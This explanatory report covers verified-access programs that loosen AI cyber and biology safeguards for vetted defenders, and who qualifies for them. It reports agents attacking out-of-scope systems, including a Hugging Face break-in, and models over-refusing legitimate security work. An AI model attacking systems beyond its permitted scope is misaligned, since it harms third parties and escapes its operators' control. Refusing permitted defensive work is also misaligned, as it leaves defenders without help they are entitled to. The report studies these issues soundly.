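# Identity-verified access to sensitive AI capabilities for nonprofits, journalists and defenders

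## Why AI companies verify users before releasing some capabilities

In a verified-access program, an AI company loosens a model's safeguards, or opens a restricted model, for people and organizations it has checked. Safeguards are the training and automatic filters that make a model refuse or block risky requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs one for security work called the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, runs another called Daybreak. Applicants show who they are, describe their work and usually accept that the company will store what they type. In exchange, the model helps them with tasks it refuses for the general public. AI companies also restrict some biology capabilities.

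AI companies verify users before releasing some capabilities because defenders and attackers often make similar requests. Suppose a volunteer at a digital-security helpline receives a suspicious file that someone sent to a client's phone. She uploads it to an AI model and asks what it does, how it survives a restart and where it sends data. An attacker who has obtained the same file could ask exactly the same questions. An accurate answer would help the volunteer clean the phone and warn other clients, but it would also help the attacker reuse the technique.

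Capabilities like this are dual-use, meaning the same analysis can protect or harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step of a repair or of a break-in. A developer that must treat all users alike can either release the capability and accept the misuse or withhold it and lose the benefit. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls this the dual-use dilemma. Shevlane noted in *Structured Access* (2022) that removing some of the information does not help much, because no version of a how-to guide teaches only the good uses. He proposed instead keeping the model on the developer's own servers and controlling who uses it and for what. For example, a company that did not want its model to diagnose patients could vet users instead of removing medicine from the training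 data.

### What a request reveals about its author

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that reading requests more carefully, instead of checking users, cannot reliably reveal intent because a malicious user can hide it. The researchers gave three leading models two requests for the same actions: search cloud storage for files whose names suggest passwords, copy them and erase the logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but all three models refused one version and complied with the other.

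Linder and colleagues propose that models judge the technical content of requests instead. Under their framework, a model would weigh how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much damage that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often honest users ask for such things. This could make refusals more consistent, but it could not distinguish the volunteer from the attacker when their requests have the same content. On its own, the framework can therefore only determine what everyone gets by default.

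Stating a good purpose has not reliably solved this problem either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made while defending live systems in a US college competition. Three models from 2024 refused or gave watered-down answers to 12.2% of the requests, and to 34.3% of those about malware analysis. The rate was 21.8% when students mentioned that they had permission and 11.6% when they didn't mention it. When the researchers removed the mention from the same tasks, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One explanation they offer is that attackers often claim to be security researchers when they try to get around a model's safeguards, so a model may learn to treat the claim as a warning sign.

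Those models are now old. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models real questions from a security forum. The models fully answered nearly all the clearly benign questions and 75.3% of the ambiguous ones, which involved dual-use techniques or left it unclear whether the asker had permission. The two studies used different questions, so comparing their figures does not measure progress. Still, the newer result suggests that defenders doing plainly harmless work meet few refusals today, and that refusals are mainly a problem for requests like the volunteer's.

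A verified-access program lets a model's response depend on information from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in the web software React. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 blocked the request or offered safer substitutes, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second example was a request for a test against a live address. GPT-5.5 declined this even for the verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model open to fewer users, built the attack and ran it on a test service. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate the design but provide little evidence of its reliability.

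### Identity, legitimacy, authorization and intent

An AI company can check who an applicant is (identity), what kind of work they do (legitimacy), whether a system's owner has permitted them to test or analyze it (authorization), and what they plan to do with the model's answer (intent). People tend to use "verified" for all four, but a passport scan is evidence only of identity.

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual applicant needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, which ties the document to the person holding the phone. A match establishes that the volunteer is the woman named in her passport, but not that she works at a helpline, and the attacker's passport may be just as genuine. Knowing a user's name still lets a company ban a person instead of an email address, and it gives investigators somewhere to start after an incident.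 In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made a similar case for record keeping by companies that rent out computing power, because it connects activity on a server to someone in the real world.

Showing that a user is legitimate takes more than proof of identity. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work, and for more sensitive access it also asks for proof such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Even good proof shows only what someone's job is, and people with real security jobs can misuse their access.

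Authorization is harder to verify when a user first applies for access, because it changes from job to job. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, may have a contract that covers one bank's network but not another's. Anthropic therefore requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The client can give the helpline volunteer permission to examine the phone, but she isn't expected to get permission from whoever wrote the malware.

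OpenAI's current Daybreak terms define cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, and include dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization or beyond the authorization given. Misuse therefore depends on authorization and intent, but most of what an applicant can upload concerns identity and legitimacy, and no document proves intent. Companies try to address this gap with promises from the user and monitoring after approval.

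### The banking model

Much of this procedure resembles know your customer (KYC), the duty of banks to verify a customer's identity, assess the risk and monitor later activity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists "strong KYC and identity verification" among the objective criteria that should decide who gets advanced capabilities.

A bank first identifies the customer. The international standard, as worded in *Recommendation 10* from CFATF, the Caribbean anti-money-laundering body, calls for "reliable, independent source documents". If the customer is a company, US banks must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it, according to *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The bank then rates the customer's risk. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA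 Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, lists the main factors as the products the customer uses, the type of customer and the location. Higher-risk customers face closer checks, for instance on where their money comes from. The bank also works out what transactions to expect from each customer so that it can spot unusual ones. If it suspects money laundering, it reports the customer to a government unit, and the international standard bars it from telling the customer.

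Each step has a counterpart in the CVP, though some are looser than others.

| Step | In a bank | In Anthropic's program |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Documents for individuals; names of major owners for companies | Photo ID and possibly a selfie for individuals; legal name, address and registration number for organizations |
| Risk rating | By product, type of customer and location | By the sensitivity of the work, in three tiers |
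| Closer checks | Source of funds, financial statements, nature of the business | Proof of past work, security controls, advance approval of tests |
| Monitoring | Comparison of transactions with expected activity | Data retention by default, with human review of automated flags |
| Response to suspicion | Report to a government unit; refusal or closure of the account | Narrowing or withdrawal of access |

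The parallel with banking is weakest at the bottom of the table. A bank that suspects a crime must by law report it, and the standard requires it to turn away a customer whose checks it cannot complete. Anthropic instead reserves the right to cut off access "in our sole discretion". Monitoring also differs. A bank can see the transfer of money that constitutes the offense, while an AI company sees only the question and the answer. Any harm may happen later on a computer the company cannot observe, so the volunteer and the attacker could leave identical records.

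Banking rules favor small applicants by allowing lighter checks where the risk is lower. The standard's examples include limited services that bring more people into the financial system. AI companies similarly leave routine security help open to everyone. Anthropic says that users can review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts without joining the CVP.

### False rejection and false acceptance

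A company that verifies users will sometimes turn away an applicant who would have used the capability properly (a false rejection) and sometimes approve one who will misuse it (a false acceptance). With the same evidence, it can usually reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other. Because honest applicants are likely to outnumber attackers, even a fairly accurate verification process can turn away far more honest people than dishonest ones.

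Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 people apply for access, 100 of them attackers, and that verification rejects 90% of the attackers and 10% of the honest applicants. It would stop 90 attackers and let in 10. It would also turn away 990 honest people, about 92% of everyone it rejects.

Approving an applicant does more good than harm on average when *p* × *H* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *B*, where *p* is the chance that the applicant will misuse the capability, *H* is the harm if that happens and *B* is the benefit if the applicant is honest. If misuse would do nine times as much harm as honest use does good, the company should approve anyone whose chance of misuse is below 10%. At 99 times as much harm, the limit drops to 1%. A company should therefore want more evidence about applicants before releasing a capability that could do more damage. This is the logic behind capability tiers,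 which are levels of access that determine which models an approved user may use and for which sensitive tasks.

Nobody can estimate these quantities with much confidence. Linder and colleagues point out that defensive benefits build up across many users, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of all harm. An average value for *H* may therefore hide the few cases that matter most. But *H* should exclude harm that attackers could have done anyway, and Campbell and colleagues observe that attackers can turn to tools without safeguards. False rejections are also less visible than false acceptances. A false acceptance may lead to an incident publicly linked to the company, whereas a rejected volunteer goes without the capability, and the company may never learn how that affected her client.

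### How the programs developed

The proposals came several years before the programs. When Shevlane described structured access in 2022, OpenAI was already limiting its GPT-3 models to approved users. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed extending KYC from banking to companies that rent out the computing power needed to train the most capable models. By 2024, as Heim and colleagues recount, a US executive order was directing those companies to identify their foreign customers. Both efforts concerned people who build models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, dealt with the people who use them, and its list of defenses included restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and purposes. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted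 Access for Cyber, the forerunner of Daybreak's access program. On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure critical software. The company did not plan to release the model generally, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, OpenAI added further tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. In June, about 150 organizations were to join the roughly 50 already in Glasswing, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On October 6, Anthropic replaced the CVP's single level of access with three tiers and said that Glasswing members would move into the highest.

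### Why small defenders are the hard cases

A large bank's security team is well placed to pass this kind of check because it has a registered employer, certified staff and a written policy on who may test what. Nonprofits, journalists and small defenders often need the same capabilities but lack the paperwork. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists nonprofits, water utilities and community banks among the organizations with limited security resources, and says that many such teams defend complex and aging systems without specialist expertise. These teams gain the most from a capable model, but their lack of specialists also leaves them with little to show a reviewer. Anthropic warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

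Journalists fit the eligibility categories even less well. A reporter who examines a suspicious file from a source is doing malware analysis, but she doesn't have a security job title. The CVP's entry tier, Defense Access, is for security staff, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and individual researchers, so she would have to apply as a researcher, and the reviewer might not agree that she is one.

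Someone who plants spyware on a reporter's or an activist's phone may work for a government that can provide real passports, a registered company and a plausible account of their work, so the attacker's application for access could look stronger than a volunteer's.

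## What the current programs require and what they release

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort approved users into capability tiers. Every tier of Anthropic's CVP includes the same Claude models, and the tier determines how far Anthropic loosens their cyber safeguards. In OpenAI's Daybreak, the tier also determines which models a customer can use, and the upper tier may get looser safeguards on a new model first. OpenAI runs separate programs for biology, most of them built around GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research.

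The rules change often. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer CVP applications within seven business days. By the start of December, it had replaced that target with a separate one for each tier. The table gives the rules as of the start of December, except for the Trusted Access for Biology Research conditions, which date from June.

| Program and tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply | Main conditions |
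|---|---|---|---|
| CVP: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business check; no default user limit; two-day review target |
| CVP: Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | Organizations | Proof of past work; up to 75 users; two-week target, currently longer |
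| CVP: Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure to test it, research on the most severe techniques | Organizations | Review with the US government; up to 25 users; no target |
| Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking of patches | Organizations, governments and individuals | Approval by OpenAI; hardware security key for individuals |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Business and enterprise organizations | Separate approval; further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
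| GPT-Rosalind: Discovery and Research | Everyday biology research (Discovery); frontier biology research (Research) | Organizations; US university labs through an academic plan | Organizational check; additional review for Research |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Biology work on OpenAI's general models | Organizations | Research purpose that fits the institution's mission; controls against insider misuse |
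| Rosalind Biodefense | Pandemic preparedness and biodefense projects | Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated, and small or midsized teams | Clear public benefit |

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's general models block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so most security work needs some kind of approval. The company is still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests the models block by mistake. Anyone can use them to look for flaws in their own source code, but Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt tests of whether a flaw is exploitable and malware analysis, which is the helpline volunteer's main task.

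Until October, the CVP loosened safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Project Glasswing partners had access to Mythos, the company's most capable model family for cybersecurity. They used it to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). All three CVP tiers now include Mythos, so even an independent bug hunter with Defense Access can use it. Mythos models cost extra on the Pro plan, Anthropic's basic paid subscription.

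**Defense Access** is the tier that best fits the volunteer. Besides malware analysis, it covers incident response (working out what an intruder did and removing them), writing rules that detect attacks, and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. It doesn't require the certificates and test reports that Anthropic demands for Red Team Access.

Organizations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in, and that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model without a person signing in, and anyone who steals one can use the model until the key expires. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication, which a fake login page can't capture, and will stop allowing long-lived API keys. These controls are meant to stop an attacker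 from stealing the helpline's login and getting its loosened safeguards without passing verification.

Some small organizations will have little control over which staff get access. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user, so the helpline's fundraiser would get the same access as its malware analyst. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns access by role. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for security staff and other employees who do security-related work. If a newsroom applies, that could include a reporter who examines suspicious files.

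**Red Team Access** adds offensive work, such as penetration tests, exploit development and imitation of known attackers. Only organizations on Enterprise or API accounts can apply. Each can have at most 75 approved users, who must all belong to the team named in the application. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts toward that limit, and an organization that exceeds it loses CVP access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

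The required security controls are also stricter. Besides phishing-resistant authentication, the organization must attest that staff use company accounts and devices it controls, that it restricts outbound network traffic, and that it runs background checks. A large security company probably does all this already, but a volunteer group whose members work on their own laptops would have to reorganize.

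The evidence Anthropic requires for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An in-house team must show that its organization takes security seriously, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty program at least 12 months old. It must also confirm that its tests are approved in advance, prove its skill, name the team and its leader, and give an approximate headcount. Government teams must meet similar requirements but don't need proof of a wider security program.

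An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name. This can be an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalog, or authority to assign entries in that catalog.

Anthropic has a separate route for smaller firms that have none of these. They must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about their testing services, and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. They also need a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A small company could meet these requirements, but a consultant who works alone could not, because they would lack a second certified tester. The same consultant could apply through the route for established firms if their firm had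 a recent CVE credit in its name. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval through either route.

**Specialized Access** is for teams that test systems whose failure could endanger the public or the economy, such as power grids, flight systems and the networks that carry payments between banks. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and describe what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government and sets no target date. It also requires single sign-on, which puts staff logins under central control, and malware protection on managed devices. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most critical infrastructure operators. Anthropic said in October that Glasswing members don't need a new approval to use current models in this tier.

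In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent.

An applicant with good evidence can still be a poor candidate. In October, Anthropic said it considers an organization's legal environment, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These factors could exclude a spyware maker with a genuine company registration. But considering the legal environment could count against an honest helpline in an authoritarian country, where activists may be especially likely to need help dealing with spyware.

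### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak's two tiers. Blue removes the automatic filters but doesn't change the model's training. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. Users in both tiers may still have some requests blocked.

OpenAI measured the difference using requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in Red, completed 95.0%. Security researchers had complained about refusals by its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3%.

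For offensive work like this, Blue makes almost no difference, and nearly all the extra capability comes from the specially trained model. The test doesn't show how well Blue handles malware analysis or incident response, its intended uses, so a helpline could still benefit from it even though a penetration tester would gain little.

Blue is also less useful on OpenAI's newest models. At the end of November, OpenAI loosened safeguards for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models such as GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra kept their standard safeguards unless the user belonged to an organization that also had Red approval. Users needed Red itself to get looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher with Blue would therefore have to choose between an older model with looser safeguards and a more capable one, such as GPT-6.2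 Astra, that has the same safeguards as for the general public and might refuse her request.

This may change soon, as OpenAI said in mid-November that it was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Riley (2026) had already reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organizations and individual researchers.

#### Why individuals are limited to Blue

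In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals. It now accepts only business and enterprise organizations for Red, though some individuals have access as exceptions. OpenAI doesn't give a reason in its rules, but one plausible reason is that Red relies on supervision that a person working alone can't provide. In an organization, an owner decides which colleagues and projects get access, and someone other than the user can notice misuse. Anthropic makes the same distinction, limiting individuals to Defense Access.

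Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, and secure their account with a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is present at sign-in. OpenAI requires a key certified under FIDO2, an open standard for signing in. The key's secret code must never leave it, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify; someone might be able to copy it to another device. OpenAI checks the key's model during registration.

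Like Anthropic's limits on API keys, this rule protects against stolen accounts. It does little to stop an attacker who applies under their own name, since they can buy a security key too. It also means that honest users can lose their Daybreak approval by turning off the account's advanced security, and must then verify their identity again. A user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account.

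#### Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber

All Red organizations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that can find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity capability as Critical, the highest level in its safety framework and one above GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating of High. Riley reports that customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must, by default, connect from approved networks. Defenders of critical infrastructure have their own group within Red.

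OpenAI's emphasis on scope follows an incident in July, when AI agents in its test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. To test whether GPT-6 Cyber would do something similar, OpenAI gave it a difficult assignment and surrounded it with vulnerable services outside the permitted scope. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In runs with the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked them.

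Verification can't remove this risk. A bank's testing team may have a genuine contract and honest staff, yet the model could still attack a system the contract doesn't cover. The test result suggests that training can make this much rarer, at least in a setting OpenAI designed to provoke it.

Even after approval, OpenAI loosens safeguards in Daybreak only once an administrator has granted access to particular users or projects and the user has then enabled Daybreak for the request. Approved staff can therefore continue ordinary work under standard safeguards.

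### Work for outside clients

Both companies restrict what approved users can do for other people. By default, CVP approval covers work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, and bug hunting that isn't for a client. Each service or product for customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic aims to decide on each request within about a week. Anthropic can remove users from the program if they serve customers without this approval.

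Anthropic treats these services differently according to how close customers get to the model:

- In a managed service, the provider's staff use Claude and give customers only finished results that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products of this kind.
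- Any other product, such as one where customers can write their own prompts, is not yet open to applications.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a malicious user can steer the model directly. If a tool returns only a patch or a security alert, its user can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic applies the same idea in Claude Security, which lets Enterprise customers scan their code with Mythos 5 but not prompt the model. A small organization could get some of the benefit this way without passing verification for direct access, but it would get only the results the tool was built to deliver.

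The rules are awkward for the helpline because its volunteer examines clients' phones, work that resembles a managed service even though nobody pays for it. Anthropic doesn't specify whether people a nonprofit helps for free count as customers. If they do, the helpline needs a second approval, and someone must sign off as a company officer. A volunteer with individual access couldn't assume that it covers client work.

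OpenAI's rules place more weight on permission. OpenAI allows approved users to analyze systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, which a client could give for her phone. But it also says Daybreak is for internal use only and prohibits its use in "customer-facing workflows". The helpline's own staff could probably analyze the phone, but the helpline couldn't let clients query the model. Companies that want to serve customers have a separate partner program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how security companies in that program build OpenAI's cyber models into the products and services that defenders already use.

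### Access through Google and Microsoft

Google also gave vetted defenders first access when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, about a week before Anthropic introduced its three tiers, as Riley notes.

Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud platforms, but Anthropic decides who gets CVP access there. Customers link their Google Cloud project or Microsoft subscription to an Anthropic account and apply through Anthropic's portal. OpenAI also requires its own approval for Daybreak on Amazon's cloud. So an applicant whom the developer rejects can't get the looser safeguards by buying the same model from a cloud company.

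### The biology programs

CVP approval does not lift Anthropic's biology safeguards, which stay on in every tier. A university team approved to analyze malware still faces the standard restrictions when it asks about viruses that infect people.

OpenAI's most specialized biology access is to GPT-Rosalind, which helps with tasks such as interpreting genetic data, designing proteins and planning experiments. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI first offered it in April to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. In September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have oversight that can prevent misuse, and restrict access to approved users in a secure environment. Amgen and Moderna were among the early customers.

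OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to GPT-Rosalind. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and interpreting laboratory protocols. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes more permissive versions of the models. Organizations need another review to move from Discovery to Research, and only a limited set of those in Research can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

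OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, even though Discovery users can access less. One possible reason is that Research customers have already passed a closer review. If so, OpenAI is replacing some of the review before approval with monitoring afterward, which could make Discovery easier to join while still limiting misuse.

Independent biologists can't get access to GPT-Rosalind. Someone authorized to represent an organization must apply, and a verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms. Labs at US universities can use a separate academic plan, for which the lab's lead scientist or another designated leader applies. That plan doesn't include API access, so a lab can't use the API to connect the model to its own software. Approval for one lab doesn't extend to the rest of the university, so a university email address isn't enough to get access.

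Organizations that need biology help from OpenAI's general models can apply for a different program. As of June, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* required applicants to have a verifiable identity, authority to apply on their organization's behalf, and a biology research purpose consistent with its mission. Approved uses included vaccine development, public health, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. A newsroom that wanted to check a claim about a dangerous experiment would struggle to qualify, because its mission is reporting.

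The program also addresses the risk that an approved organization's staff will misuse its access. The application form includes an attestation that the organization has channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organization must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about suspected misuse or unauthorized access. These conditions resemble the controls of a large laboratory, and a small nonprofit might have to create most of them to apply.

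The Rosalind Biodefense program is more open to small teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated, and small or midsized teams among those who can apply if their project has a clear public benefit. OpenAI covers the cost of access. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, which funds vaccine development. SecureDNA uses the model to screen orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. The program therefore helps organizations with a defensive biology project, but not researchers who want fewer refusals in their daily work.

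### How BioTIER draws a tier boundary

A company that offers tiers must decide which questions belong in each. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, shows one way to do this in biology. As SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains, 15 experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote 542 prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds. They divided the prompts by who should receive an answer:

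- 249 prompts seek the most dangerous information, and models should refuse them for everyone.
- 149 prompts concern dual-use research, and models should refuse them for the public but answer verified researchers.
- 144 prompts are harmless, though some are close to dangerous topics, and models should answer them for everyone.

Verification changes the correct response only for the 149 dual-use prompts. A virologist with excellent credentials should still get a refusal for the most dangerous questions, and a high school student should get an answer to the harmless ones. Anthropic's cyber rules have a similar structure, with code review open to anyone, help with extortion prohibited for everyone, and verification relevant to the work in between. The prompt counts reflect SecureBio's test design, so they don't show what share of real biology questions should require verification.

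SecureBio combines the dangerous and dual-use prompts into a single refusal score, which measures how well a model protects information from unverified users. The score doesn't show where a model draws the upper boundary. For example, a model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts but answered all 149 dual-use ones would score about 63%. A model that refused 63% of the prompts in each group would get the same score but give the public more than 90 answers that nobody should receive. Separate results for the two groups would distinguish these models. To test a verified-access program, an evaluator would also have to check whether the model answers the dual-use prompts from a verified account.

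Of 52 models, the least cautious refused fewer than 10% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts, while the most cautious refused almost all of them. Many models answered every harmless prompt, and the lowest score was 75%. When cautious models refused harmless prompts, it was usually because the topics were close to dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in cybersecurity. In both fields, verification can most help people whose legitimate work is close to dangerous topics.

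That boundary can move even when a researcher's credentials don't change. Over three months of testing, SecureBio saw refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rise by almost 30% on the dangerous and dual-use prompts after Google added a refusal mechanism to its API. The model still answered harmless questions as often as before. Over the same period, refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell, and those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A biologist whose questions fall in the dual-use group might therefore need verified access for work she could do without it a month earlier.

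## The main views on who should get access

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to deciding who should get a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic picked about 50 organizations, while OpenAI invited anyone who could pass its checks to apply and planned to approve thousands of individuals. Others have since argued that both companies neglect the defenders who most need help, that AI companies shouldn't be the ones choosing, or that nobody should have to prove their identity to use a general-purpose AI tool. Some people hold more than one of these views.

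### A few crucial defenders first

The case for Project Glasswing starts from Anthropic's claim at the launch that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe ones. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video tool that many programs use, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

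In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic couldn't safely release Mythos Preview to everyone, because no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers without also stopping defenders.

Fixing a software flaw takes longer than finding it. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain that developers must test each patch for conflicts, and that the people who run the software must then test it again while keeping their systems online. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. If attackers get a powerful model on the same day as defenders, they can use the flaws it finds before anyone has safely fixed them.

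That is an argument for a head start, and the reason to give it to so few organizations is that some of them maintain software nearly everyone runs. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the launch partners. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A repair by such a partner also protects people who will never have access to Mythos. If Apple fixes the flaw that a piece of spyware exploits, for example, the helpline volunteer's client is safer after her next phone update.

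Some researchers use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability and its wide availability. Ee and Kraprayoon note that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have tended to lag the best models by about eight months.

The head start is one part of a broader strategy that Ee, Kraprayoon and their colleagues named "differential access" in a 2025 report. Its aim is to shape access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. A developer can choose among three approaches, which become stricter as the capabilities become more dangerous:

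- Promote Access suits low-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with early access or financial incentives.
- Manage Access suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer verifies users and sorts them into tiers. A major software supplier might get a model with minimal safeguards, while a startup gets one that can demonstrate a flaw but won't plan a full attack on a named target.
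- Deny by Default is for capabilities that would give ordinary criminals the power of a national intelligence service, or that would exploit flaws too fast for the usual disclosure process to work. Only a few defenders get access, under strict vetting and continuous monitoring.

To choose an approach, the developer rates the model's cyber skills, for example on the UK AI Security Institute's scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and uses the highest score in any area. It then considers how securely each group of defenders could use the model and how much other people depend on that group.

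Even Deny by Default should help defenders who never use the model. For example, a government could keep a dangerous system to itself and use it to run realistic test attacks for other organizations.

Glasswing falls between the two stricter approaches. The 2025 report proposed a similar coalition, a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", as a form of managed access. But Glasswing has few members and no plan for general release, so it is closer to Deny by Default.

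The main objection is that giving a few defenders early access delays all the others. Restrictions don't stop adversaries who build their own models, steal someone else's or wait for an open one. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media in June that restricting advanced AI creates an imbalance because policies bind defenders but not attackers. He was responding to a government order, but his point also applies to restrictions set by companies. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, concede that it delays benefits, makes a developer's claims about its model harder to verify and divides organizations into those with access and those without.

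The objection is weakest for flaws in shared software, since everyone who installs the patch benefits. It is stronger for work that a small organization must do itself, such as examining a suspicious file or repairing a custom system that no Glasswing partner maintains. The value of the head start also depends on how much gets repaired before it ends. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them rather than finding them.

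### Anyone who passes objective checks

A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI said it didn't consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

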